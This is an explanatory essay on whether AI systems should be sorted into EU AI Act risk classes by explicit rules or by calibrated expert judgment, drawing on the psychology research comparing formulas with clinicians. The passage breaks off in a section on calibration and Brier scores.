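# Mechanical Rules or Expert Judgment in Classifying the Risk of AI Systems

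## What it means to classify an AI system by risk

Classifying an AI system or model by risk means assigning it to a class that determines which duties apply to it. Legislatures, public bodies and AI companies all do this for much the same reason, which is to place the heaviest duties where they expect the most harm. A spam filter and a program that scores loan applicants may use similar software, but a mistake by the loan program can prevent someone from buying a home, while a mistake by the filter usually wastes a few seconds. If a regulator required the same tests and paperwork for both, the requirements would be needlessly strict for the filter or too lenient for the loan program.

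There are two broad ways to classify AI systems by risk. One is to apply explicit rules, such as lists of uses, points formulas and numerical limits. The other is to have experts weigh the evidence on each system, ideally experts whose earlier judgments have been checked against what later happened.

### The classes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm includes damage to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. Most accounts of the Act describe four classes.

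| Class | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | A ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts CVs; credit scoring; AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery | A long list of duties |
| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; AI in video games | Few duties or none |

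The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices. The newest ban, on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Most systems are in the lowest risk tier and face almost no rules.

Companies and regulators argue mainly about the high-risk class, because it brings many duties. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists the main ones. A provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and records, inform users and arrange for human oversight. It must also run a quality management system and ensure adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

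A system can enter this class in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law already covers. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit, unless an exception in Article 6(3) applies. In most cases the provider classifies its own system. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

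*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three risk classes in the Act rather than four, because some legal scholars do not accept that the transparency duties mark a separate risk level. The paper also points out that a system's purpose can change its class. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace unless it is used for medical or safety reasons, in which case the system counts as high-risk.

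The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, moved them to two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in an Annex III use
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law covers.

The amendment gives late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt from the duties until their providers change the design significantly. However, providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) of high-risk systems meant for public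 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It will therefore be some years before anyone can observe how well the high-risk class picks out the systems that do harm.

### Facts, classes and duties

Classifying an AI system by risk involves three steps that are easy to confuse. The first is gathering facts about the system, such as its purpose, its users, the data it handles and its performance in tests. The second is combining those facts to assign a class, and the third is deciding what the class entails.

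The dispute between rules and experts is mainly about how to combine the information about a system. Psychologists have argued over the same step since the mid-twentieth century, and their terms are useful here. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways to combine data about a person, which may include interview ratings, test results and life history. A human judge can think the data over informally, perhaps with colleagues, or a formal procedure such as an equation can produce the answer.

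A fixed rule can combine facts that took judgment to gather. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, psychiatric staff rated patients on 30 variables, some of them highly interpretive, and a formula with fixed weights then combined the ratings. Similarly, an official classifying an AI system may need experience and tact to find out how recruiters really use a piece of software, and may then apply a rule that leaves no discretion.

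Deciding what legal consequences a class carries is a political task, no matter who assigns systems to the class. A legislature could double or halve the duties without reclassifying any system. Gasiola and colleagues read the EU's classes as different ways of treating a risk. In their reading, a ban avoids the risk, and the high-risk duties reduce it to an acceptable level. For systems in the minimal class, the legislature accepts the risk because it judges that the burden of regulation would outweigh the benefits.

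The steps affect each other in practice. Heavy duties give a provider a reason to seek a lower class, which it can sometimes get by describing the facts differently. Even so, it helps to know which step a critic is objecting to. A complaint that the high-risk duties cost too much doesn't justify replacing a list with a panel of experts, and a complaint that providers conceal how their systems work justifies it only if the panel would be better at finding out.

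### Mechanical rules, actuarial rules and expert judgment

A mechanical rule is a fully specified procedure that always gives the same class for the same inputs. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) treats the term as a synonym for "algorithm", meaning a step-by-step process, clear enough for a computer to carry out, that turns data into a decision. The rule can be simple. Grove and Meehl include a fixed and perhaps arbitrary cutoff on a single variable.

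An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose weights come from recorded outcomes of past cases. A life insurer, for example, sets its prices using tables of how many customers of each age died. Recht contrasts this with a tax credit, where a hard limit applied to a household's income and expenses determines whether it qualifies. That decision is also mechanical, but the limit did not come from the outcomes of earlier claimants.

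Expert judgment means that a specialist weighs the evidence in a way nobody has fully written down. This definition is deliberately loose. Recht notes that Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book set off the debate, used "clinical judgment" for more or less anything informal that goes on in a specialist's head. An expert can give reasons for a decision without being able to give a procedure that would let someone else reach it.

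Most rules for classifying AI systems resemble the tax credit much more than the life table. Legislators chose the terms, usually after consultation and bargaining, and did not derive the weights from outcome data. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's original impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. The Commission may add a use to Annex III if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed, so it compares new uses with the existing list rather than with a measured rate of harm.

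In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tallied 21 factors for each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He gave every factor the same weight, which is why Grove and Meehl call the method crude, but he could compare each total with the parolee's later record. Nobody has comparable records showing how AI systems were classified and what harm they later caused. This matters for any argument that relies on the reputation of actuarial methods, because a rule can be perfectly consistent and still sort systems by features that have little to do with harm.

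Classification takes several forms in practice:

- With a list of uses, the class follows from what the system is for, as in Annex III.
- With a points score, an assessor rates several features, adds up the ratings and reads the class off the total.
- With a numerical threshold, the class changes when one measured feature passes a set value, such as the amount of computation that went into training a model.
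- With a capability test, testers set the model demanding or dangerous tasks, and the class depends on what it manages to do.
- With a panel decision, several experts examine the system, discuss it and settle on a class, much as a parole board does with a prisoner.

Lists, scores and thresholds are mechanical to the extent that two people classifying the same system would enter the same inputs. A panel relies on expert judgment. A capability test is mechanical if it has a fixed pass mark, but it involves judgment if the tester has to interpret a near miss.

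### An example: a tool that ranks job applications

A tool for ranking job applications might read CVs and other data about candidates, compare them with the job description or with records of past hiring, and give the recruiter a score for each person or a list of the top five. The recruiter can overrule it. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its online help desk for the AI Act, describes a nearly identical tool and classes it as high-risk because recruiters use the ranking as a primary input to their decisions, and because the tool could push down or exclude candidates of one gender or with disabilities.

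Under a list, the classifier looks up the tool's use. Recruitment is on the list, so a recruitment tool is high-risk unless an exception applies. The help desk exempts some software that recruiters use, such as a tool that only schedules interviews, because it has no part in choosing anyone. The classifier needs few facts, mostly about the tool's purpose and function, and doesn't need to know its error rate or how many people it will process.

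A points score needs more judgment. Suppose an agency rates systems from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: how serious the harm to one person could be, how many people the system affects, how hard a mistake is to undo, and how far users rely on the output. A total of 8 or more means high-risk. An official gives the ranking tool 2, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 9, so the tool is high-risk. If the provider then persuades the official that recruiters read every application anyway, the reliance rating drops to 0 and the total to 7, and the tool is no longer high-risk. The official adds up the ratings mechanically both times, but has to judge how far recruiters rely on the tool.

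A panel might consist of an employment lawyer, a statistician and a former recruiter. They would read the documentation and could ask for a test in which the tool ranks pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. They might learn that the tool was built on ten years of hiring records from a firm that rarely hired women. The list and the four questions have no place for that fact, but a panel can give it as much weight as it seems to deserve. Another panel might give it less weight, or never ask about the hiring records. The provider would also find it harder to predict the panel's decision before building the tool.

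In this case all three methods would probably give "high-risk". They are more likely to disagree about an unusual version of the tool, such as one that a small charity uses to rank a dozen volunteer applications before someone reads them all. The list may well still classify it as high-risk, the score probably would not, and the panel's answer would depend on who its members were.

### Two kinds of error and who pays for them

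Any of these methods can put a dangerous system in a low class or a harmless one in a high class.

When a dangerous system is put in a low risk class, the harm falls mainly on the people it affects. If the ranking tool marks down women and escapes the high-risk duties, rejected applicants lose jobs they should have had, and most of them never learn why. According to the Commission's overview of the Act, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. The employer also loses some good candidates, while the provider saves the cost of compliance. *Self-Service or Not* (2026) notes that failure to comply with the Act can bring significant penalties. The provider faces these only if the authorities notice the mistake.

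When a harmless system is placed in a high-risk class, its provider faces extra documentation, testing and delay. Customers may then pay more, or go without a useful product because its maker has decided not to sell it. The burden is heaviest for small firms, since much of the work is the same whatever the size of the company. Regulators who check harmless systems also have less time for dangerous ones. In 2026, EU legislators amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component" because they found it so unclear that it risked covering systems beyond what the risk justified. The definition now excludes components that serve only purposes such as convenience or performance.

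The effects of classifying a system too high are easier to see than the effects of classifying it too low. A provider can calculate its compliance costs and send the figure to a minister, but rejected applicants rarely know that others share their complaint. If the provider also chooses the class, it would pay for a class that is too high but bear only part of the harm from one that is too low.

For a given set of facts, a change that reduces one error tends to increase the other. If the agency in the example lowered its cut-off from 8 to 7, the ranking tool would be high-risk on either account of how recruiters use it, but so would every harmless system with a total of 7. A panel that chooses the higher class when in doubt also tends to miss fewer harmful systems and classify more harmless ones as high-risk.

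In the simplest case, placing a system in the high-risk class is justified when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the cost of the duties, *p* is the probability that they would prevent a harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. Providers can estimate *C* fairly well. For a hiring tool, *p* is mostly guesswork, and estimating *H* means deciding how much weight to give an unfair rejection, which is a question of values on which a statistician has no special authority. Regulators have so far left that question open. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for AI regulation has specified in measurable terms what level of risk is acceptable.

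## The case for explicit rules

The oldest evidence in favour of rules is Burgess's 1928 parole tally, which gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors he had, such as having held a job. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

Prison psychiatrists had also judged whether each man was likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. In Recht's figures, which cover 1,000 men and two psychiatrists, the psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time. Burgess's rule predicted success for anyone with ten or more favourable factors, and those predictions were right 86% of the time. For predicted violations, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the rule 51%. Grove and Meehl, who count 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, report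 that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the rule at predicting success and far worse at predicting failure. On either account, a sum that a clerk could do was about as accurate as trained doctors, or more so. It also gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists left some cases undecided.

### Studies that compare formulas with experts

Psychologists repeated the comparison in other settings. A 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

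The gap was wider in the 1941 study of psychiatric patients, in which a formula combined 30 ratings supplied by staff. The formula correctly predicted the outcome of electroshock therapy for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatrists did so for about 45%. The psychiatrists probably had an advantage, because a staff meeting decided afterwards whether the treatment had worked, and their forecasts may have influenced that decision.

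By 1954, when Meehl published his book, about 20 studies had compared a formula with clinicians' judgment. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one, by Grove and Meehl's later count.

The largest review is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The psychologist William Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000, and Grove and Meehl had described its design in 1996. The team searched for studies published in English since the 1920s that compared at least one human prediction and one mechanical prediction with what happened. They found 136, on topics including cancer recovery, college grades, parole violations, business failures and football results. They excluded any study in which the two methods predicted outcomes for different people, or in which the formula had information that the human lacked. In most of the remaining studies,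 the human had all of the formula's data and more, so the design favoured the human.

For each study, the team took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods. They counted a result as clear only if the gap was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. 63 studies clearly favoured the formula, 65 were about equal, and 8 favoured the human. (The 1996 article, which reported the results early, gives 64, 64 and 8.) The eight studies that favoured the human had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the humans' extra information. Recht reports a similar pattern in a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, where 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38% were about level and 10% favoured clinical judgment.

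Nearly half of the studies in Grove's review were ties between formula and expert. Supporters of rules count these in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once calculated that deciding about a patient in a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas aren't always cheaper. In 1996 a commercial computer report on a common personality test cost about $30, while a psychologist who earned $30 an hour could usually interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes, which comes to $5 to $20.

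Evidence from medical diagnosis gives the case weaker support. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concluded that rules and doctors probably differ because they set different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. A rule that misses fewer illnesses but wrongly flags more healthy patients as ill may be no better than a doctor at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

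### Consistency and the cost of noise

Most explanations of these results start from the fact that a formula is consistent and people are not. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, is about this inconsistency. It describes an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters, who set premiums, independently priced the same cases. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two premiums, as between $9,500 and $16,700, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. Claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by 43%.

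An audit like this doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Two underwriters who quoted $9,500 and $16,700 for the same customer could not both be right, even though nobody at the company knew the correct premium. An AI regulator could measure its own noise the same way, by having several officials assess the same file independently.

The statistics behind the argument are simple. Suppose that several experts estimate the same quantity. Their bias is their average error, and their noise is the standard deviation of their errors, which measures how widely the estimates spread around their own average. The mean squared error, a common measure of overall inaccuracy, is then:

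mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A rule whose scores are always 3 points too high has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9. Experts whose scores average 1 point too high, with noise of 4, have a mean squared error of 1 + 16 = 17. The rule is more accurate even though it is more biased. The experts would have to get their noise below about 2.8 to be more accurate than the rule.

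The example favors the rule by considering only a single case. A rule that is 3 points out on one AI system may be 10 points out on another because it ignores something that matters there. Averaging can also make the experts more accurate. If their errors are independent, averaging two assessments halves the squared noise from 16 to 8 and lowers the total to 9, the same as the rule's. Averaging three lowers it to about 6.3. A regulator that can pay several people to assess every system separately can therefore reduce noise without adopting a rule, though at several times the cost of a single assessor.

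### Formulas built without outcome data

AI regulators have no records of past outcomes to fit a formula to, so the most useful studies for them are those in which a formula did well without being fitted to outcomes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a method designed for that situation. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He used the patients' real diagnoses only to test the equations.

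Of the 29 equations, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The average correlation with the real diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations. Even when Goldberg built each equation from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

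Goldberg's algebra shows where the gain comes from. *G* is how closely a psychologist's weights match the best possible weights, *Re* is how well the best equation predicts the diagnosis, and *Rs* is how well the imitating equation predicts the psychologist's own ratings. The imitating equation's accuracy is *G* × *Re*, which for the average psychologist was 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is *G* × *Re* × *Rs*, plus a term for any valid insight the equation misses. With an *Rs* of 0.77, the first part was about 0.24, and the insight added less than 0.05. The psychologists noticed things their equations missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from those insights.

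In the same data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, higher than the typical equation's. Replacing that average with an equation lowered the correlation slightly. Averaging had already removed most of the noise that an equation would have removed.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked whether the formula needed the expert's weights. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor's effect, and then tried equal weights. The table gives correlations with the real outcome in four of their comparisons.

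| Outcome | Judges | Equations imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

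Equal weights beat the judges every time, and they beat weights fitted to past outcomes in three of the four rows. Random weights did about as well as the imitations of the judges, or better. This undercuts one explanation of Goldberg's result, that the equations worked because they had captured each expert's own way of weighing the factors, since it was enough to know which factors to count and in which direction.

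Exact weights matter so little because two totals built from the same factors tend to rank cases in much the same order. If two factors *X* and *Y* are unrelated and measured on the same scale, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights are also unreliable in small samples. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 past cases for each factor to do better than equal weights. The method requires someone to put the factors on a common scale first, and a higher value on each factor must point toward the same outcome whatever the values of the others.

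Under this approach, experts still have the important job of choosing what to look for and recording it. Dawes argues that people are good at both tasks but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

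Dawes also describes a case that resembles regulation more closely than medical diagnosis does. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on the three criteria they named: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The bullet that scored highest on the resulting formula was better at stopping attackers and less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

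The case shows that a points formula can settle a dispute without any outcome data, provided that the parties agree on what to count. But it was an easy test, because all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Sharper trade-offs would have made the disagreement about weights harder to set aside.

### Why scoring on averages favours a formula

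Recht offers a mathematical reason for the formula's success. A method that uses only recorded facts has no basis for treating people differently when those facts are identical, so it should give them all the same prediction. Let *q* be the share of such a group for whom the event happens. If predictions are judged by their average score, the best prediction for the group depends only on *q* and the scoring method. With the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), the best prediction is *q*.

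For instance, suppose 3 out of 10 parolees with the same record reoffend. Predicting 0.3 for each of them gives an average Brier score of 0.21, and no other single number gives a lower one. Suppose an expert instead predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, but has no information that separates those who will reoffend from the rest. The expected score is then 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance of each prediction from 0.3, so it is the noise term from the earlier equation.

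On these terms the statistician wins almost by definition, and Recht calls the contest a rigged game. The argument assumes a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. It doesn't cover an expert who learns a decisive fact from outside the data, such as that a regular filmgoer has broken a leg and will stay home.

Supporters of rules can accept most of this. A regulator that classifies thousands of systems has good reason to care about its average performance, though Recht replies that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case. A more serious problem for supporters is that the argument requires a good estimate of *q*, so it is limited to actuarial rules. For AI systems, it therefore supports collecting outcome records more strongly than it supports any list of uses that a legislature has drawn up without such records.

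### Whether the experts were too weak

Critics of these studies often say the researchers tested the wrong people. A university vice-president told Dawes that his results only proved he had used poor judges and that better ones would do better.

Grove and Meehl looked for this effect and did not find it. The judges in their 136 studies ranged from novices to people with many years of relevant experience, and included highly qualified medical specialists. Professional training and experience made little or no difference to how they fared against the formula. In the full report of 2000, the formula's advantage also held across different types of data, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview.

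The results for individual judges are similar. Of Goldberg's 29 psychologists, five beat an equal-weight formula and none beat the best fitted one. In another study, bank loan officers chose five financial ratios to see, then predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes found that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

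Feedback may not be enough to bring judges up to the formula's accuracy. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges immediately after each of 861 cases whether they had been right, and they still did not come close to a simple equal-weight formula. Grove and Meehl describe the wider evidence on feedback as conflicting. Where feedback helps, it seems to bring weaker judges up to the level of the better ones without taking the better ones past the formula. Grove and Meehl also object that critics apply a double standard when they allow the expert to learn from mistakes but expect the formula to stay as it is.

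*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of online notes last revised in 2025, raises a subtler doubt. Researchers often ask experts which features they look at and then test them on those features. If experts have little insight into how they decide, the test may leave out information they use. But this cannot explain results like those from the study of college counsellors, whose predictions were no better than ones based on two numbers, even though the counsellors also had interviews and a thick file.

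Some of the experts were clearly good. The judgments of Goldberg's best psychologist had a correlation of 0.39 with the real diagnoses, well above the typical equation and also above equal weights. Goldberg could identify that person only because he had the diagnoses. He found that neither consistency nor agreement with the group reliably picked out the best judge. A regulator without outcome records might employ an excellent assessor and be unable to identify them.

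Another objection is that every case is unique, so rates from past cases do not apply. Grove and Meehl respond by asking the reader to imagine two six-chamber revolvers, one with one chamber loaded and the other with five. Someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose the first gun, even though a single trial leaves nothing to average.

A more serious worry is that rules go out of date as the world changes. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy unless someone keeps updating them, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within a few years. Grove and Meehl accept that rules need rechecking, but point out that an expert's habits also come from past cases and can go out of date too. Changing a published rule at least leaves a record. But an expert can start using a new fact the same day, while an official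 list may take years to amend.

### The legal case

Lawyers have reasons other than accuracy to prefer rules. The most practical is predictability, since a company that can read a rule can work out its product's class before spending money to build it. This matters especially in the EU, where the provider usually classifies its own system and so needs a method it can apply without the regulator's help.

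Rules also promote equal treatment. If two companies sell near-identical hiring tools, a rule that uses the same facts about both will put them in the same class. With expert judgment, one company may face years of extra duties because a stricter official read its file. Dawes points out that a university that admits an applicant with a low score for a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, a regulator that excuses one provider after a sympathetic hearing owes the others the same hearing.

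A third advantage is that outsiders can check a rule. If an official gives a hiring tool 3 out of 3 for the number of people it affects, the provider can challenge that rating with sales figures, and a court can redo the addition. A panel's overall impression is harder to challenge, because the panel may not know exactly what produced it. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* argues that even if risk formulas in criminal sentencing are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, and so are easier to control democratically and to improve over time. This advantage depends on publishing the formula, because a secret one is as hard to challenge as a panel that doesn't explain its ratings.

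Explicit rules take work to write, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed when that work is worthwhile. In his terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to create, because lawmakers must study the matter in advance. Standards take more work to use, because every driver has to guess what "unreasonable" means and every court has to decide.

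A rule is worth its drafting cost when people will use it often. Suppose that writing a detailed rule for hiring tools costs €3 million more than writing a vague standard, and that the rule saves the provider and the authority a combined €2,000 per system. The rule pays for itself after 1,500 systems. If only a dozen such systems appear, it would be cheaper to judge each one as it comes. By this reasoning, rules suit common, fairly similar products better than rare, dissimilar ones.

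Kaplow adds that rules can influence behaviour more than standards, because people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. Under a vague standard, some providers will overestimate what an official would later demand and others will underestimate it, and the harm from underestimating may occur before any official looks at the system.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates two choices, when the law gets its content and how detailed that content is, and examines the burden each places on the people who write the law and the people who apply it. Kaplow argues that the usual complaint against rules, that they catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, often confuses these choices. A crude rule does worse than a panel that weighs ten factors, but lawmakers could write many of those factors into the rule. For example, if a list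 of high-risk uses catches a charity's tool for ranking a dozen volunteers, the legislature can add an exemption for small numbers of unpaid posts. Someone has to draft that exemption, and every provider of a hiring tool then has to read it, so it is worth adding only if there are enough such charities.

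## The case for calibrated expert judgment

Lawmakers can write exemptions only for the kinds of cases they foresee, so the argument for experts begins with the facts that no exemption covers.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl argued for formulas in his 1954 book, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. A sociologist's equation predicts who will go to the cinema and gives Professor X a 90% chance of going tonight. The family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate after hearing this. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare. In Meehl's 1957 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction*, none of the 750 people the sociologist used to build and check the equation had a broken leg.

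Even without data on broken legs and cinema visits, the sociologist can correct the forecast by recognizing that an unfamiliar fact belongs to a familiar class. A broken leg is one of many injuries that keep people at home, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that involve moving about. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a provider built its CV-ranking tool on the records of a firm that rarely hired women can suspect a problem without having seen another tool like it.

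Grove and Meehl acknowledge that facts that are individually rare may be common in total. Suppose that 100 facts could each overturn a formula's answer, and that each turns up independently in one case in 500. About 18% of cases would then have at least one. A regulator could not list all 100 in advance, and would see most of them too rarely to work out how much weight to give them.

### New capabilities and new uses

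A broken leg, the standard example of a fact that should override a formula's prediction, is at least a familiar event. With AI, the decisive fact may be something that did not exist when the rule was written. Lawmakers cannot list a use nobody has thought of, and an agency cannot include a question about an unknown capability in its points score. Broad wording helps somewhat, since "recruitment" covers hiring tools that nobody has invented yet. But broader wording also catches more harmless systems, and amending a list can take years.

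Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, worked for several years with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They wanted to know when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), also set out what someone needs in order to build and use a formula:

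- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- an outcome that can be measured reliably
- a body of similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

A regulator of advanced AI models would struggle with most of these because it has few records of outcomes, and next year's models may differ from last year's in important ways.

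Novelty is a problem for experts too. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, which experience of ordinary fires would not have prepared them for. But a good expert can often notice that a case is unfamiliar. Some doctors realise that a patient's symptoms fit no illness they know and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis, and Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a sign of real expertise. An official who applies a fixed list to a new kind of system still gets a class, with no warning that the system is unlike anything the drafters considered.

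Meehl similarly limited his own claim. According to Recht, he thought statistical rules could replace clinicians only on questions with a short list of possible answers, and considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. Whether a system is "high-risk" or "not high-risk" is a question of the first type. But working out how an unfamiliar system might hurt someone is open-ended, and someone has to do that before the system can be sensibly classified.

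### When to trust intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both follow the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in defining intuition as recognition, meaning that something in the situation calls up a pattern the expert has stored in memory. Nurses in one study of a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but when researchers questioned them about particular babies, they identified a range of signs. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a rule written from the textbooks would have left them out.

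Intuition of this kind develops under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must be able to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet both conditions, and so does poker, because good bets pay off over time even though any one may lose. Share prices and long-term political events do not meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied highly educated and experienced forecasters for many years and found that their long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

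Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Neither condition depends on rank or length of service. Someone can hold a senior post for thirty years without finding out which of their judgments were wrong. Feeling confident doesn't show that a judgment is accurate, either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about his judgments.

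Experts may also be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A specialist who attacks AI models to find security flaws may learn within minutes whether an attack has worked, and so can become good at finding flaws. The same specialist gets almost no feedback on predictions about whether a model will contribute to a serious accident three years later. A regulator should therefore be wary of treating skill at finding flaws as evidence of skill at predicting accidents.

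Kahneman and Klein use these conditions to reinterpret the studies in which formulas outperformed experts. Most of those studies involved noisy or very complex situations, where formulas do better because they use weak clues consistently. None clearly showed clinicians missing a strong clue that the formula had found. This strengthens the case for experts wherever strong clues exist, as when a test shows that a tool marks down every CV with a woman's name. It strengthens the case much less if the clues to future harm are mostly weak, since a consistent formula would then probably do better once someone had the data to build it.

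### Calibration and the Brier score

An expert is calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. If a calibrated expert gives each of 50 AI systems a 20% chance of a serious incident within two years, about 10 should have one. But even if the incidents are independent, the number will vary by chance, falling between 5 and 15 about 95% of the time, so 50 forecasts are enough to detect large calibration errors but not small ones.

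An expert needs both to be calibrated and to tell cases apart. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome averaged over many forecasts, rewards both. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose 10 of the 50 systems have an incident. The table compares three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 50 systems | 0.16 |
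| B | 60% for 10 systems, 6 of which had an incident; 10% for the other 40, 4 of which did | 0.12 |
| C | 100% for the same 10 systems as B; 0% for the other 40 | 0.16 |

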